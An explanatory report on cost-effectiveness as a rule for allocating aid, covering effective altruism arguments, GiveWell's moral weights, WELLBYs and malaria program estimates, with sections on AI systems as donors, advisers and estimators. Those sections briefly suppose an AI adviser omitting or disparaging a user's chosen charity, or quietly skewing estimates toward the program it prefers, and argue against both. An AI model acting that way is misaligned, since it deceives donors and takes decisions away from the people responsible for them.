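# Cost-effectiveness as a rule for how AI should allocate aid, and the objections to it

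## Cost-effectiveness as a rule for a helper with limited resources

Cost-effectiveness is the good that a helper does per unit of resource spent, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Health economists use it to set priorities. Since 2011 it has also been the working standard of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They hold, roughly, that aid should go where each dollar helps most. The question of where aid should go now also arises for AI systems, which check charity research, advise donors and, in a few small trials, make donations themselves. In this report, the allocator is the person, institution or AI system that decides who gets limited help, and the recipients are the people the allocator means to help.

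### Four terms

In *Effective Altruism*, Pummer and MacAskill (2019) illustrate cost-effectiveness by comparing the cost of saving a life in two cases. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities for donors, estimates that handing out bednets prevents one death from malaria for around $3,500. The US government typically spends around $9.5 million to save a life. On those figures, bednets are about 2,700 times as cost-effective.

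The counterfactual is what would have happened without the help. The charity Nothing But Nets told donors that a $10 net can save a life, but most children who get a net would have lived without one. The economist Jeffrey Sachs allowed for this and estimated that a hundred nets, costing $1,000, save one child a year for the five years that nets last, or $200 per life. GiveWell (2017), which reprints this calculation from a book by the philosopher Peter Singer, estimates that its own top charities spend roughly $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, based on 2021 figures.

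Marginal cost-effectiveness measures how much good the next dollar would do, rather than the average good done by all the dollars so far. Ord (2013) estimates in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* that eradicating smallpox cost about $1.5 billion and has saved more than 100 million lives, at less than $15 each. Although that average is excellent, another dollar spent on smallpox treatment today would save nobody, because the disease is gone.

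Opportunity cost is the good that the same resources would have done in their best other use. Ord imagines a budget of $40,000 for fighting blindness. It could pay to train one guide dog and its owner in the United States, or for surgery that cures more than 2,000 people in Africa of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection. The opportunity cost of training the dog and its owner is therefore more than 2,000 cures.

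People often confuse cost-effectiveness analysis with cost-benefit analysis. Cost-benefit analysts value a benefit by what its recipient would pay for it, so the same cure counts for more when a rich person gets it. In cost-effectiveness analysis, analysts count cures or years of healthy life, regardless of the recipient's wealth.

### The argument for the rule

The moral half of the argument goes back to Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, muddy clothes or no, and Singer held that a refugee in Bengal has the same claim on us as the child in the pond. He was mainly asking how much people should give. In a later postscript he also said what they should give to: aid "of whatever type is most effective". Ord supplied the other half, which is evidence that the types differ enormously. Put together,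 the argument runs like this:

1. The allocator's resources are finite, so a dollar that goes to one option cannot go to another.
2. Equal benefits to different people count equally, whoever and wherever those people are, and it is better to give a benefit to more people than to fewer.
3. The options differ greatly in the good they do per dollar, and the allocator can tell, at least roughly, which ones do more.
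4. So an allocator that picks a much worse option leaves people without help that the same money would have brought them, and they lose more than the others gain.
5. An allocator ought not to accept that loss without a reason of comparable weight.
6. So, unless there is such a reason, the allocator ought to fund the option that does the most good per dollar.

Premise 1 holds for an AI system too. It has a finite amount of money entrusted to it, finite computing power, and finite attention from the humans who review its work. In a light-hearted experiment, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven AI agents a $5 card each to spend as they liked (*AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*). One of the agents that chose a charity needed a researcher to complete the payment. This took fifteen minutes of salaried time, which cost about $10, twice the amount of the gift.

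Premise 2 is more contestable than it looks, because it involves adding up benefits across people. Nearly everyone agrees that restoring sight to twenty people is better than restoring it to two. But suppose, as Pummer and MacAskill do, that curing a mild headache is worth 0.01 units of wellbeing and preventing a death is worth 1,000. Simple addition then ranks curing 200,001 headaches above saving two lives, which many people find absurd. The argument doesn't need simple addition, only the claim that the number of people helped matters when the benefits are similar in kind, as they are in the trachoma case. How to weigh benefits of different kinds is a separate problem, that of moral weights.

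The numbers behind premise 3 come from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a compendium whose second edition appeared in 2006. Ord took its estimates for 108 health interventions and compared them in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, each of which stands for one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. For $1,000, the worst intervention averts 0.02 DALYs, the median one 5 and the best 300. So the best does 15,000 times as much good as the worst and 60 times as much as the median. Ord answers the worry that such measures are crude by arguing that reasonable disagreements about how to count a DALY change the results by a factor of two at most. He adds that if the best intervention were ten times worse than estimated, and the worst ten times better, the best would still do 150 times as much good as the worst.

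That reply works better against disputes over values than against plain mistakes. In 2011 GiveWell examined the same compendium's estimate for deworming and found errors that had made the published figure wrong by a factor of around 100. If the figure for Ord's best intervention were overstated by that much, the intervention would really avert 3 DALYs per $1,000, which is below the median. The options surely differ a great deal, but an allocator who takes the top option on a published list may not be choosing the best one, or even a good one.

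Premise 5 depends on the stronger of Singer's two versions of his principle. The strong version says that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do it without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The moderate version requires this only when we wouldn't have to sacrifice anything morally significant. Singer believes the strong version but offers the moderate one because it is hard to reject, and either is enough for a person choosing between new clothes and famine relief. But if an allocator moves the $40,000 from the dog to the surgeries, a blind American goes without a guide dog. That is a morally significant loss, so the moderate version doesn't require the move. Somebody loses in nearly every choice an allocator makes, so the rule needs the strong version, under which a larger gain can outweigh a real loss.

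The main objections target different parts of this argument. Critics who appeal to justice reject premise 2 as it stands because they think it also matters how badly off the recipients are and how the benefits are distributed among them. Some add that rights can supply the weighty reason that premise 5 allows for. Premise 3 draws the most objections. Skeptics about measurement doubt that the allocator can tell which options do more. Skeptics about foresight say that anyone can estimate only a small part of an act's effects. Critics who want institutional change think the list of options is too short because it takes laws and economic arrangements as given. Zuolo's *Beyond Moral Efficiency* expresses their complaint by distinguishing effective actions, which reach their goal, from efficient ones, which make the best use of a fixed amount of resources. The movements of Gandhi, King and Mandela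 were effective, although few people would have called them efficient at the start. Those who defend the standing of recipients object that premises 2 and 3 let the allocator decide what counts as a benefit.

### A weak rule and a strong one

"Cost-effectiveness" can mean two different rules. Under the weak rule, doing more good per dollar is one strong reason to fund an option, but other reasons can outweigh it. Under the strong rule, the allocator always funds the option with the highest estimated good per dollar.

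Most philosophers who defend effective altruism defend the weak rule. Pummer and MacAskill claim only that we have most reason to benefit others as much as possible "at least defeasibly and if other things are equal", and they define effective altruism so that its followers must not violate moral constraints, such as those against lying and stealing. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, argues that it is better to do more good than less, but leaves open whether anyone is obliged to. He is drawn to the utilitarian view that helping people more is always morally better, but his argument does not depend on it.

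Ord's reasoning combines the weak rule with a claim about how large the competing moral considerations are, although his language is stricter. He writes of a "moral imperative" and sees no serious moral factor on the other side. He grants that treating a million people in a fairly affluent city may be less fair than treating a million spread between the city and the poorer countryside, but he denies that it is so much less fair as to cancel 99 percent of the value. This seems right, and it shows when the difference between the rules matters. If one option does a hundred times as much good as another, the weak and strong rules will almost always pick the same one. If the gap is 30 percent, a modest consideration of fairness or doubt about the data can reverse the choice.

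GiveWell uses such estimates to direct large sums, but it rejects the strong rule. GiveWell (2011) endorsed the goal of doing the most good per dollar but argued that following direct estimates is a poor way to reach it, because the estimates omit factors that are hard to quantify and because they vary widely with small changes in their assumptions. In line with that view, GiveWell currently calls its cost-effectiveness analyses the most important input into its grants but not the only one, and uses them mainly to see whether a program clears a bar. Since May 2026, that bar has been six times the good done per dollar by giving cash to people in extreme poverty so that they can consume more.

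If one program is estimated at nine times the benchmark and another at seven, the strong rule gives the first every dollar until its marginal value falls to that of the second. GiveWell's staff would treat both as eligible and give heavy weight to other factors, such as the organizations' track records.

So none of these writers holds the strong rule literally. It still deserves attention because it is by far the easiest rule to implement in an AI system. A developer can give the system a table of estimates and tell it to fund the top row. It is much harder to specify when a track record should outweigh two multiples of the benchmark.

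### Three roles for an AI system

The rule's authority over an AI system depends on whose decision the system is making. UK Fundraising's *AI and fundraising* notes that people already give some AI agents a budget to spend on selected items. Novikau is testing a platform, zooidfund, where donors' own agents assess requests for help and can fund them directly.

The argument is strongest in this first role. Much of what excuses a human donor from the rule is personal. Chappell accepts that effective altruism may be one project among many in a well-rounded life, and Pummer and MacAskill do not say how far reasons to help strangers should yield to reasons to favor oneself or one's family. An AI system spending entrusted money has no family with a competing claim on it, and should not spend it on its own tastes. The system is limited by its mandate. A funder who restricts a budget to blind people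 in Ohio has ruled out the trachoma surgeries, and Ord himself notes that health budgets normally come with restrictions of this kind. Within the mandate, the premises and the worry about mistaken estimates both apply in full, and there may be no human to catch a mistake before the money is paid.

An AI system can also advise someone who is spending their own money. Suppose a user, whose father was blind, wants to give $500 to a guide dog school. The argument for cost-effectiveness may well apply to the user, who could do far more for blind people by giving the same amount elsewhere. Chappell thinks an ineffective gift is harder to excuse than a small one for this reason, since choosing a more effective charity usually costs the donor nothing extra, unlike giving more. But he also thinks it unreasonable to criticize someone for backing an excellent cause that falls short of the best. An adviser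 that takes both points seriously will mention the comparison and then help with the gift the user chooses. It may redirect the user's money only by persuading the user, so it has no warrant to leave the guide dog school out of its answer, or to describe the school as worse than it is, in order to do more good overall.

Advising is harder to separate from deciding than this suggests. Novikau points out that delegating a donation involves many decisions, including which recipients to shortlist, which cases to investigate further, how to judge the evidence and how much to give. A system that narrows a thousand charities to three has done most of the choosing, even if the user makes the final choice.

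In the third role, the system supplies estimates, or criticism of estimates, to an institution that makes its own decisions. Renaissance Philanthropy, which sets up philanthropic funds, is building a system called Overhang to do this. According to its *A Trillion-Dollar Industry Deserves a Better Engine*, Overhang lists thousands of possible interventions in a problem area and estimates the impact and cost-effectiveness of the most promising. GiveWell has had AI models criticize its own research. Its *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) says staff spent about 75 minutes per report, mostly sorting useful criticisms from useless ones. About 85 percent of the criticisms from mid-2025 models were useless, and the models often attached precise figures to them without a solid basis.

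Here the rule applies to the institution, which has its own view of how far to trust an estimate. The AI system owes the institution an accurate estimate with an honest range. Adjusting the estimate to favor the program it judges best would take the decision away from the people responsible for it. It would also distort their method, even when the system's judgment is sound. If the system quietly lowers an estimate because the charity has a weak track record, and GiveWell's staff then mark the charity down for the same reason, that doubt is counted twice.

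## Comparing lives, health, income and wellbeing

An allocator can have accurate estimates of what each program achieves and still not know which one to fund, because the programs achieve different things. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* gives a rough example in which $10,000 might double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot (a birth deformity that causes pain and hampers walking) in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria.

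Suppose a donor can either prevent two deaths with malaria medicine or double 15 people's consumption for a year with cash. Choosing the cash implies that preventing one death is worth at most 7.5 of those doublings, while choosing the medicine implies that it is worth at least 7.5, even if the donor never thought of a number. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, by IDinsight, a research organization that runs surveys for GiveWell, says that every policymaker and foundation with a limited budget already assigns values to lives and incomes, though not explicitly.

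An allocator that judges each case as it comes, without a fixed rate of exchange between averting deaths and raising consumption, can end up achieving less of both. Suppose it has $10,000 to spend in each of two districts. In the first, it could avert two deaths or double 15 people's consumption, and it chooses cash. In the second, it could avert one death or double 30 people's consumption, and it chooses medicine. In total it averts one death and doubles consumption for 15 people. The opposite choices would have averted two deaths and doubled consumption for 30 people, which is better however much a death counts for. An allocator with a single rate can't make this mistake, because choosing cash in the first district means that averting a death is worth at most 7.5 doublings, and choosing medicine in the second means that it is worth at least 30.

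### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell states its rates as moral weights, which are the values it gives to different benefits relative to one another. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1. On that scale, GiveWell (2025) assigns 84 to averting the death of a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. Averting a year lived with disability, defined as the loss of the equivalent of one full year of healthy life, counts as 2.3. Averting a year with a condition rated half as bad as death therefore counts as 1.15.

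Doubling a person's consumption for a year is worth one unit, whatever their starting level. Someone living on $300 a year gains one unit from another $300, while someone living on $50,000 would need another $50,000 to gain the same. Raising a person's consumption from *a* to *b* for a year is worth log₂(*b*/*a*) units.

GiveWell illustrates its weights by comparing two simplified programs. The first averts the deaths of 100 children at an average age of about one. Each death averted at that age has a weight of 127, so the program produces 12,700 units. The second cures 100 cases of clubfoot in both feet. The severity rating is 0.237 and the benefit lasts 50 years, so the program produces 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units. If the two programs cost the same, the first does 4.7 times as much good.

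GiveWell's weight of 2.3 on a year of disability comes from its weights on death rather than from a judgment about disability. Its researchers divided the value of averting a death at each age from ten upward by the average years of life remaining at that age, and averaged the results. When they first did this, in 2020, the weight on a year of disability fell from 3.3 to 2.3. Programs that treat anemia or clubfoot lost 30 percent of the value of their health benefits, although the researchers did not base the change on new evidence about living with those conditions.

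In 2008 GiveWell's staff preferred to look for the best programs under several definitions of value and let donors choose among them, rather than use a single set of weights. Later, each staff member set their own weights, and GiveWell combined them. By early 2019 this method gave 48 units of value to preventing a child's death and 85 to preventing an adult's. But the staff knew little about the lives of the people they were trying to help, and the weights could change when employees joined or left.

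A survey of poor households in Ghana and Kenya then led GiveWell to put both figures at 100. That more than doubled the value of a child's life relative to income. The age curve came a year later. GiveWell (2020) asked about 70 of its largest donors whom they would rather save at different ages. It gave their answers 60 percent of the weight, years of life lost 30 percent, and the views of one staff member near the median 10 percent. The researchers scaled the curve so that malaria deaths under and over age five still averaged 100. (They no longer do, because newer data on the ages of malaria victims have since moved the two figures to about 116 and 73.)

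GiveWell gave donors in rich countries the largest say in how much a Nigerian newborn counts against a Nigerian adult, which may seem odd. Its main reason was that the donors' curve looked the most plausible, partly because it distinguished newborns from one-year-olds. This comes close to choosing a source because it gives the expected answer. In GiveWell's defense, there is no independent measurement to check the curve against, and the staff member's weights had nearly the same shape. The choice also made little practical difference, since the new curve raised the estimates for GiveWell's malaria and vitamin A charities by only 4 to 13 percent relative to cash transfers.

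The value of preventing a death relative to doubling someone's consumption for a year matters far more, and the donor survey did not ask about it. GiveWell's figure for this ratio is 100. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) reports a staff figure of 47 and an estimate of 230 from the household survey.

GiveWell itself calls the approach unsatisfactory, describing it as a set of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments with no clear rationale. The weights also leave out things like autonomy, which may be one of the main benefits of contraception.

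GiveWell has nonetheless kept the weights. Its *How We’re Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) sets out plans for 11 research teams and includes no plan to revise the weights. The amount of money that depends on them has grown. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and its partner Good Ventures would commit $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028.

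### Other ways to set the rate

DALYs put death and illness on one scale without a survey of donors. They count a death as worse the more years the person had left, so a newborn's death counts for slightly more than a five-year-old's. Most people GiveWell has asked think the five-year-old's death is worse. If each child in the malaria example would have lived another 68 years, as Kenyan life tables suggest, the malaria program averts 6,800 DALYs and the clubfoot program 1,185, so the malaria program's lead grows from 4.7 times to 5.7. DALYs also raise a worry about discrimination, because they count a life with a disability for less. They leave out income, so they cannot help an allocator choose between medicine and cash.

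Economists compare the value of survival with money by estimating the value of a statistical life. Some look at wages. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death for $50 more pay, they are trading risk for money at $500,000 per death. Others ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. Estimates from rich countries tend to value a year of life at 2.5 to 4 times a year's income. Estimates from poorer countries range from about 0.6 times in rural Bangladesh to about 7 times in China. GiveWell had not used this literature when it last updated its weights, and the estimates vary so widely that they seem unlikely to settle what the weights should be.

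Coefficient Giving reviewed these studies and decided that it had been undervaluing health. It now values averting a DALY at two natural-log units of income, or about 2.9 doublings, compared with GiveWell's 2.3 doublings. The two weights are close, but that is weak evidence that either is right, because Coefficient Giving deliberately stayed near GiveWell's weights. It did so partly out of respect for GiveWell's reasoning and partly because it gives so much of its own money on GiveWell's advice.

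Coefficient Giving values averting a DALY at $100,000, and it measures programs against giving a dollar to someone with an income of $50,000. In late 2025, it set its funding bar at roughly 2,000 times that benchmark, so a health program clears the bar if it averts a DALY for $50 or less.

The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by the happiness they create, instead uses wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one extra point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The measure appeals because people only have to report how satisfied they are, rather than predict how they would feel if they were richer or healthier, which psychologists have found people do badly.

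In its 2020 paper, meant to demonstrate the method, the Happier Lives Institute estimated the value of income from randomized trials of cash transfers in Kenya. The cash raised life satisfaction by about 0.26 standard deviations at first, and the gain shrank by about 32 percent a year. The researchers added the effects on other household members and converted the total into the value of doubling one person's consumption. They then estimated the life satisfaction a child loses by dying before age five, and the family's grief.

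The answer depended on why death is bad. Under deprivationism, a death is as bad as all the satisfaction the person loses, so averting a young child's death is worth 154 doublings. Under the time-relative interest account, future satisfaction counts for less when the person has weaker psychological ties to their future self. A toddler's ties are weak, so the figure falls to 33. An allocator could not determine from life satisfaction surveys which view is correct.

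### The neutral point

WELLBYs are also hard to apply to saving lives, because someone who rates their life at 3 out of 10 hasn't said whether it is better than no life at all. An analyst has to choose a neutral point, the score at which a life is exactly as good for the person as not existing. The value of saving a life in WELLBYs is then the person's satisfaction minus the neutral point, multiplied by the years gained.

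Suppose that a child whose life a charity saves will live another 60 years at a satisfaction of 5, and that the charity spends $5,000 per life saved. (The satisfaction score and the years are invented for illustration; the cost is within GiveWell's range for its top charities.)

| Neutral point | WELLBYs per life saved | WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 60 |
| 2 | 180 | 36 |
| 3 | 120 | 24 |
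| 4 | 60 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

A program that makes people happier without lengthening their lives has the same value in every row, so it compares better with a program that saves lives when the neutral point is higher.

The lowest and highest neutral points in the table both have implications that are hard to accept. If the neutral point is 0, no life can be worse than not existing, however much torment it contains. If it is 5, saving someone who would go on to rate their life at 4 harms them, though many people with that score would want to live. Researchers can ask people where they would put the neutral point, but an allocator would still have to decide whether to accept their answers.

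In 2023, GiveWell estimated that StrongMinds, a charity that provides psychotherapy for depression, creates 17 WELLBYs per $1,000, compared with 70 for insecticide-treated bednets. It concluded that GiveWell's top charities were more cost-effective. The Happier Lives Institute, which had recommended StrongMinds to donors, disputed the estimate. Much of the disagreement was about evidence, such as how long the effects of therapy last and how far they spread to the rest of the household. A trial could settle some of these questions. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Research Agenda*, StrongMinds planned one for 2026, and the institute hopes to use the results in 2027.

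A trial of therapy can't measure the value of saving a life. In the invented example, therapy produces 17 WELLBYs per $1,000, and saving lives produces more than that only if the neutral point is below about 3.6. Bednets also reduce illness and raise incomes later in life, so the real threshold would be somewhat higher. Both groups could agree on every fact about StrongMinds and bednets and still rank them differently.

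### A lower bar for programs that raise incomes

Because of its doubts about the weights, GiveWell announced in June 2025 that it would set a lower bar for livelihoods programs, which aim to raise poor people's incomes. A donor who values extra consumption twice as highly as GiveWell does would consider a program that just clears this bar about as good as most of GiveWell's health grants.

In an example published by GiveWell, a health program is rated at 10 times the benchmark of cash transfers under the standard weights, and a livelihoods program at 6 times. For a donor who values consumption twice as much, both programs rate 12. The health program's rating also rises because children who escape serious disease tend to earn more as adults, and those earnings account for about a fifth of the program's value. This donor would therefore accept a rating of 6 for a livelihoods program where a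 donor using the standard weights would require 10.

Of the health program's rating of 10, about 2 comes from later income and 8 from deaths averted. Only the 8 depends on the value given to averting a death. If averting a death is worth *R* doublings, a livelihoods program needs a rating of 2 + 0.08*R* to match the health program. The table applies this formula to the ratios discussed so far.

| Doublings of consumption per death averted | Where the ratio comes from | Livelihoods rating needed |
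|---|---|---|
| 230 | Survey of households in Ghana and Kenya | 20.4 |
| 154 | Happier Lives Institute, deprivationism | 14.3 |
| 100 | GiveWell's standard ratio | 10 |
| 50 | The donor for whom GiveWell set the lower bar | 6 |
| 33 | Happier Lives Institute, time-relative interest account | 4.6 |

The lower bar protects only against undervaluing income, yet the household survey suggests that GiveWell may be undervaluing lives. On GiveWell's podcast, Julie Faller, who oversees several of its research teams, explained the choice by saying that many people she respects in the field think GiveWell undervalues income. She also liked having some grants that don't rely on GiveWell's estimates of the burden of disease, which could all be wrong in the same way. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, gave the second reason little weight. In GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective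 Ways to Reduce Poverty*, from 2026, he presented the livelihoods work partly as a service to donors whose moral views differ from GiveWell's. The research plan for 2026 describes the expansion as a hypothesis to test over two years.

Suppose a livelihoods program competes with the health program, and health scores 10 to livelihoods' 7 on the standard weights but 12 to 14 on the other donor's. An allocator that takes the standard weights as its best guess and acts on them alone gives everything to health. This is simple and consistent, but if the other donor is right, it loses a seventh of the good it could have done.

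An allocator could instead average the two views according to how likely it thinks each is to be correct, but the result depends on the choice of unit. If the allocator holds the value of a death fixed, so that the second view doubles the value of consumption, livelihoods comes out ahead once the second view is more than 60 percent likely. If it holds the value of consumption fixed, so that the second view halves the value of a death, the threshold is 75 percent. The two moral views are the same in both calculations, and neither determines which unit to hold fixed.

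Splitting the budget avoids that problem. The allocator assigns each view a share of the money and spends it on the programs that rank highest under that view. With an even split, it achieves 8.5 of a possible 10 if the standard weights are right, and 13 of a possible 14 if the other donor's are. It never does very badly on either view, but it has to choose the shares and may spend one on mediocre programs because nothing better is available. Coefficient Giving keeps separate budgets for people alive today, farm animals and the far future, but has mostly used a single set of weights within its work on human health and income. In 2020, GiveWell considered something similar on a small scale, a pot of money for grants that look good on "other reasonable moral weights".

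The lower bar falls between these options. Unlike a fixed share, it doesn't oblige GiveWell to spend anything on livelihoods if no program is good enough. But if the standard weights are right, every dollar that goes to a program rated 6 when one rated 10 still needs money does 40 percent less good than it could have. That loss seems reasonable for a limited trial, since GiveWell's donors disagree about the weights and its staff aren't satisfied with them either. The lower bar would be harder to defend as a permanent rule without an argument for why the allowance is a factor of two and why it applies only to income.

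### Weights that an AI system can state and change

An AI system that recommends medicine over cash has used a rate of exchange between health and income, even if nobody gave it one. If the rate is never stated, nobody can tell whether a surprising recommendation reflects new evidence about malaria or an odd valuation of children's lives. Researchers have inferred such rates from language models' choices, and a developer has no good reason to assume that a given model's rates match anyone's considered views. The rates should therefore be an explicit input, separate from the estimates of what each program achieves.

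The weights should also be adjustable. GiveWell already has an online tool in which donors enter their own weights and see how its top charities compare. Few donors know how many years of doubled consumption they think a child's life is worth, but an AI adviser can tell them at what value the ranking changes. In the $10,000 example, preventing malaria deaths beats cash for anyone who thinks preventing a death is worth more than 7.5 doublings. But the example doesn't count the infant deaths that cash prevents or its benefits to neighbors who receive nothing. Mainly because of these benefits, GiveWell's researchers concluded in 2024 that cash does about three times as much good as they had previously thought. Tripling the cash figure raises the threshold to roughly 22, which is still below every ratio in the table, so the donor doesn't need to choose among them. With the ratings of 7 and 10,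 however, the ranking changes at about 62 doublings per death, well within the range of serious disagreement. The adviser should then explain what the choice depends on and leave it to the donor.

An AI system that spends money under a mandate can't refer every such choice back to its funder, so the funder should write the weights into the mandate, or at least name a published set to use by default. The system should apply them consistently across the whole budget, or it will repeat the mistake of the two districts. It also shouldn't work out new weights for each request. GiveWell tries to avoid large swings from year to year because charities can't plan around them, and a model whose weights depended on the phrasing of a prompt would be much less predictable. When the weights do change, the funder should make the change and the system should record it, because otherwise someone could make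 almost any program rank first by adjusting the weights after the estimates are in.

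## Estimating the benefit of each dollar

Even with moral weights settled, an allocator has to work out how many deaths a program averts and how much it raises incomes. Analysts calculate these numbers by multiplying a series of smaller estimates, because nobody can tell which children would have died without the help.

In June 2025, GiveWell recommended a $10.4 million grant to the charity Malaria Consortium for seasonal malaria medicine in Chad. Community workers go door to door once a month, for four or five months of the year, giving young children a course of antimalarial drugs. The inputs in the table come from GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)* (2025), and the last column shows the result of multiplying them.

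| Step | GiveWell's estimate | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child reached | $8 | 1.3 million children |
| Yearly risk of dying from malaria without the medicine | 0.48 percent | 6,260 deaths expected |
| Share of those deaths in the malaria season | 70 percent | 4,380 deaths |
| Reduction in those deaths from the medicine | 79 percent | 3,460 deaths averted |
| Value of averting each death | 116 units | 401,000 units |
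| Size of the grant | $10.4 million | 0.038 units per dollar |

This comes to about $3,000 per death averted, which is 11 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's cash benchmark. A dollar spent on the benchmark is therefore worth about 0.0035 units.

### Adjusting the first estimate

Trial results rarely carry over unchanged to a new place. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) lists as one of its main doubts that an observational study of large programs found smaller effects than the randomized trials did. In Chad, GiveWell expected the program to reach 77 percent of eligible children in the new districts in 2026, compared with 87 percent where it was already running. GiveWell also lowered the expected death rate by 6 percent to allow for the new malaria vaccines. It normally deducts another 6 percent because some parents don't give their children the second and third days' doses,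 which they are supposed to give at home.

The table includes only the benefit of averting young children's deaths, which makes up 79 percent of the program's main benefits. Averting deaths among older people makes up 4 percent, and higher income in later life makes up 17 percent. Including all three raises the rating from 11 to about 14. GiveWell then adds 34 percent for other effects, such as preventing nonfatal illness, and takes off 8 percent for risks specific to the charity.

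An estimate also has to account for what other funders would have done. GiveWell puts the chance that its money displaces theirs in Chad at 10 percent, partly because the new districts had never had the program. Displaced money usually still does some good elsewhere, so GiveWell deducts only 7 percent. The deduction can be much larger where other funders are more active. In an example from Nigeria, GiveWell (2024) estimated that $3,000 averts 1.3 deaths before this adjustment and 1.0 after it.

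The final rating for Chad is 16 times the benchmark. GiveWell tested it by varying one input at a time across a range that it thought had a 50 percent chance of containing the true value. Varying the cost per child from $7 to $10 gives ratings between 12 and 18, while varying the death rate from 0.1 to 0.8 percent gives ratings between 5 and 28.

The death rate is also the input with the weakest data. Two standard sources give estimates of malaria deaths in Chad that differ by more than a factor of two, and as far as GiveWell can tell, neither uses direct records of what children there die from. GiveWell used to rely on one of them, but later concluded that it had substantially underestimated malaria in Chad, and now gives the two equal weight. Before reaching that conclusion, GiveWell had made what was supposed to be its last grant there, in 2023, and Malaria Consortium had begun to shrink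 its local team. GiveWell resumed funding the next year, but it lists limited local capacity as a risk to the expansion.

Ratings also vary by place. GiveWell rated the same medicine at about 9 in *Malaria Consortium — Renewal Grant for SMC in Nampula Province, Mozambique* and about 7 in *Malaria Consortium — SMC Renewal in South Sudan (October 2024)* (2024). An AI adviser that gives a donor one figure for "malaria medicine" hides this difference.

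### An example with $1 million

Suppose an allocator has $1 million and three programs to choose from. All the figures are invented and round.

| Program | What $1 million does | Units of value |
|---|---|---|
| A: malaria medicine | Averts 200 deaths, at $5,000 each and 127 units per death | 25,400 |
| B: cash transfers | Raises the consumption of very poor families | 10,000 |
| C: policy campaign | Has a 2 percent chance of producing 2,000,000 units | 40,000 expected |

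The figure for C is an expected value, which is the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability. The campaign will most likely achieve nothing, but if the three estimates were equally reliable, the strong rule would still give C the whole million.

The choice between A and B depends on the moral weights. A donor who values extra consumption 2.54 times as highly as GiveWell does would rate B at 25,400 and be indifferent between the two.

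That threshold assumes that A only averts deaths. If A also raises later income in the same proportion as the Chad program, it gains another 5,200 units, and these, like B's units, increase as the donor values consumption more. The two programs then tie only if consumption counts about 5.3 times as much. The comparison therefore depends heavily on malaria's effect on later income, which is one of the most disputed numbers in GiveWell's work.

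### Doubts about later income

In *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers*, the Happier Lives Institute (McGuire, Plant and Dupret, 2022) pointed out that GiveWell attributed 34 percent of the benefit of bednets to the extra income that children would earn as adults. Taken at face value, this meant that nets were four times as cost-effective as cash at raising incomes. The institute found this suspicious because the purpose of giving cash is to raise incomes.

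If income made up 34 percent of A's total benefit, A would produce about 13,100 units through income alone, more than B produces altogether. A would then be the better choice for every donor, including one who cared only about poverty, and nobody would need to decide how to weigh a death against a year's consumption. Because that conclusion would be so convenient, the 34 percent estimate needs strong evidence.

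The evidence came from two studies comparing people who grew up before and after twentieth-century campaigns to eliminate malaria by spraying DDT in the Americas and India. GiveWell cut the measured effect by 30 percent because bednets in Africa today are a very different program. McGuire and colleagues thought this cut was too small. GiveWell had cut its estimate for deworming by about 90 percent to allow for differences in setting, even though the deworming studies were closer in place, time and method to the programs it funds. The malaria death rate had also been nearly three times as high in the countries studied as it would be in the countries receiving nets.

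They also found four studies that GiveWell hadn't used. Adding them lowered the estimated income gain for each year of childhood without malaria from 2.3 to 1.4 percent. Altogether, their changes cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of nets by 29 percent, or 26 percent after a reader caught an arithmetic error.

GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, a December 2025 review of its own mistakes, found that its estimates of income effects had been inconsistent. Later income had made up 10 to 40 percent of the estimated benefits of its top charities, and after corrections the range is 20 to 32 percent. GiveWell made the estimates consistent by starting from its figure for malaria and adjusting it for each of the other programs, so if the malaria figure is too high, that error carries over to the others.

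GiveWell accepted part of a related criticism. The Happier Lives Institute noticed that the income gains in the main deworming study faded over time, while GiveWell assumed that they lasted 40 years. The institute first calculated that accounting for the decline would cut the estimated value of deworming by at least 60 percent. GiveWell replied that it would also start from a higher initial gain, which reduced the cut to 10 to 30 percent. The institute's researcher thought that was reasonable.

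McGuire and colleagues think that eliminating malaria probably did raise incomes, so the dispute is about the size of the effect. The size matters little for the Chad program, which would still rate about 13 with no income benefit. It matters more for a net program rated 10, which would fall to 7.4 under their changes. Whether such a program should still get money depends on what else the money could do.

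### Diminishing returns and the funding bar

The example treats every dollar given to A as equally useful, but charities usually run out of their cheapest opportunities. Suppose A can avert deaths for $5,000 each with its first $500,000, but must then move to districts with less malaria, where averting a death costs $15,000. Giving A the whole million would then avert about 133 deaths, worth 16,900 units. Splitting the money equally would produce 12,700 units from A and 5,000 from B, or 17,700 in total. An allocator that compared the charities' average benefit per dollar would still give A the whole million, because A's average is far higher.

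Funders allow for this when they set their bars. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell sets its bar where it expects to have enough money for everything above it, so it lowers the bar when it expects more money. GiveWell estimates that the cut from 8 to 6 this year may allow around $90 million in grants it might not otherwise have made. The malaria medicine in South Sudan, rated about 7, was below the bar when GiveWell funded it in 2024 but would clear the bar today.

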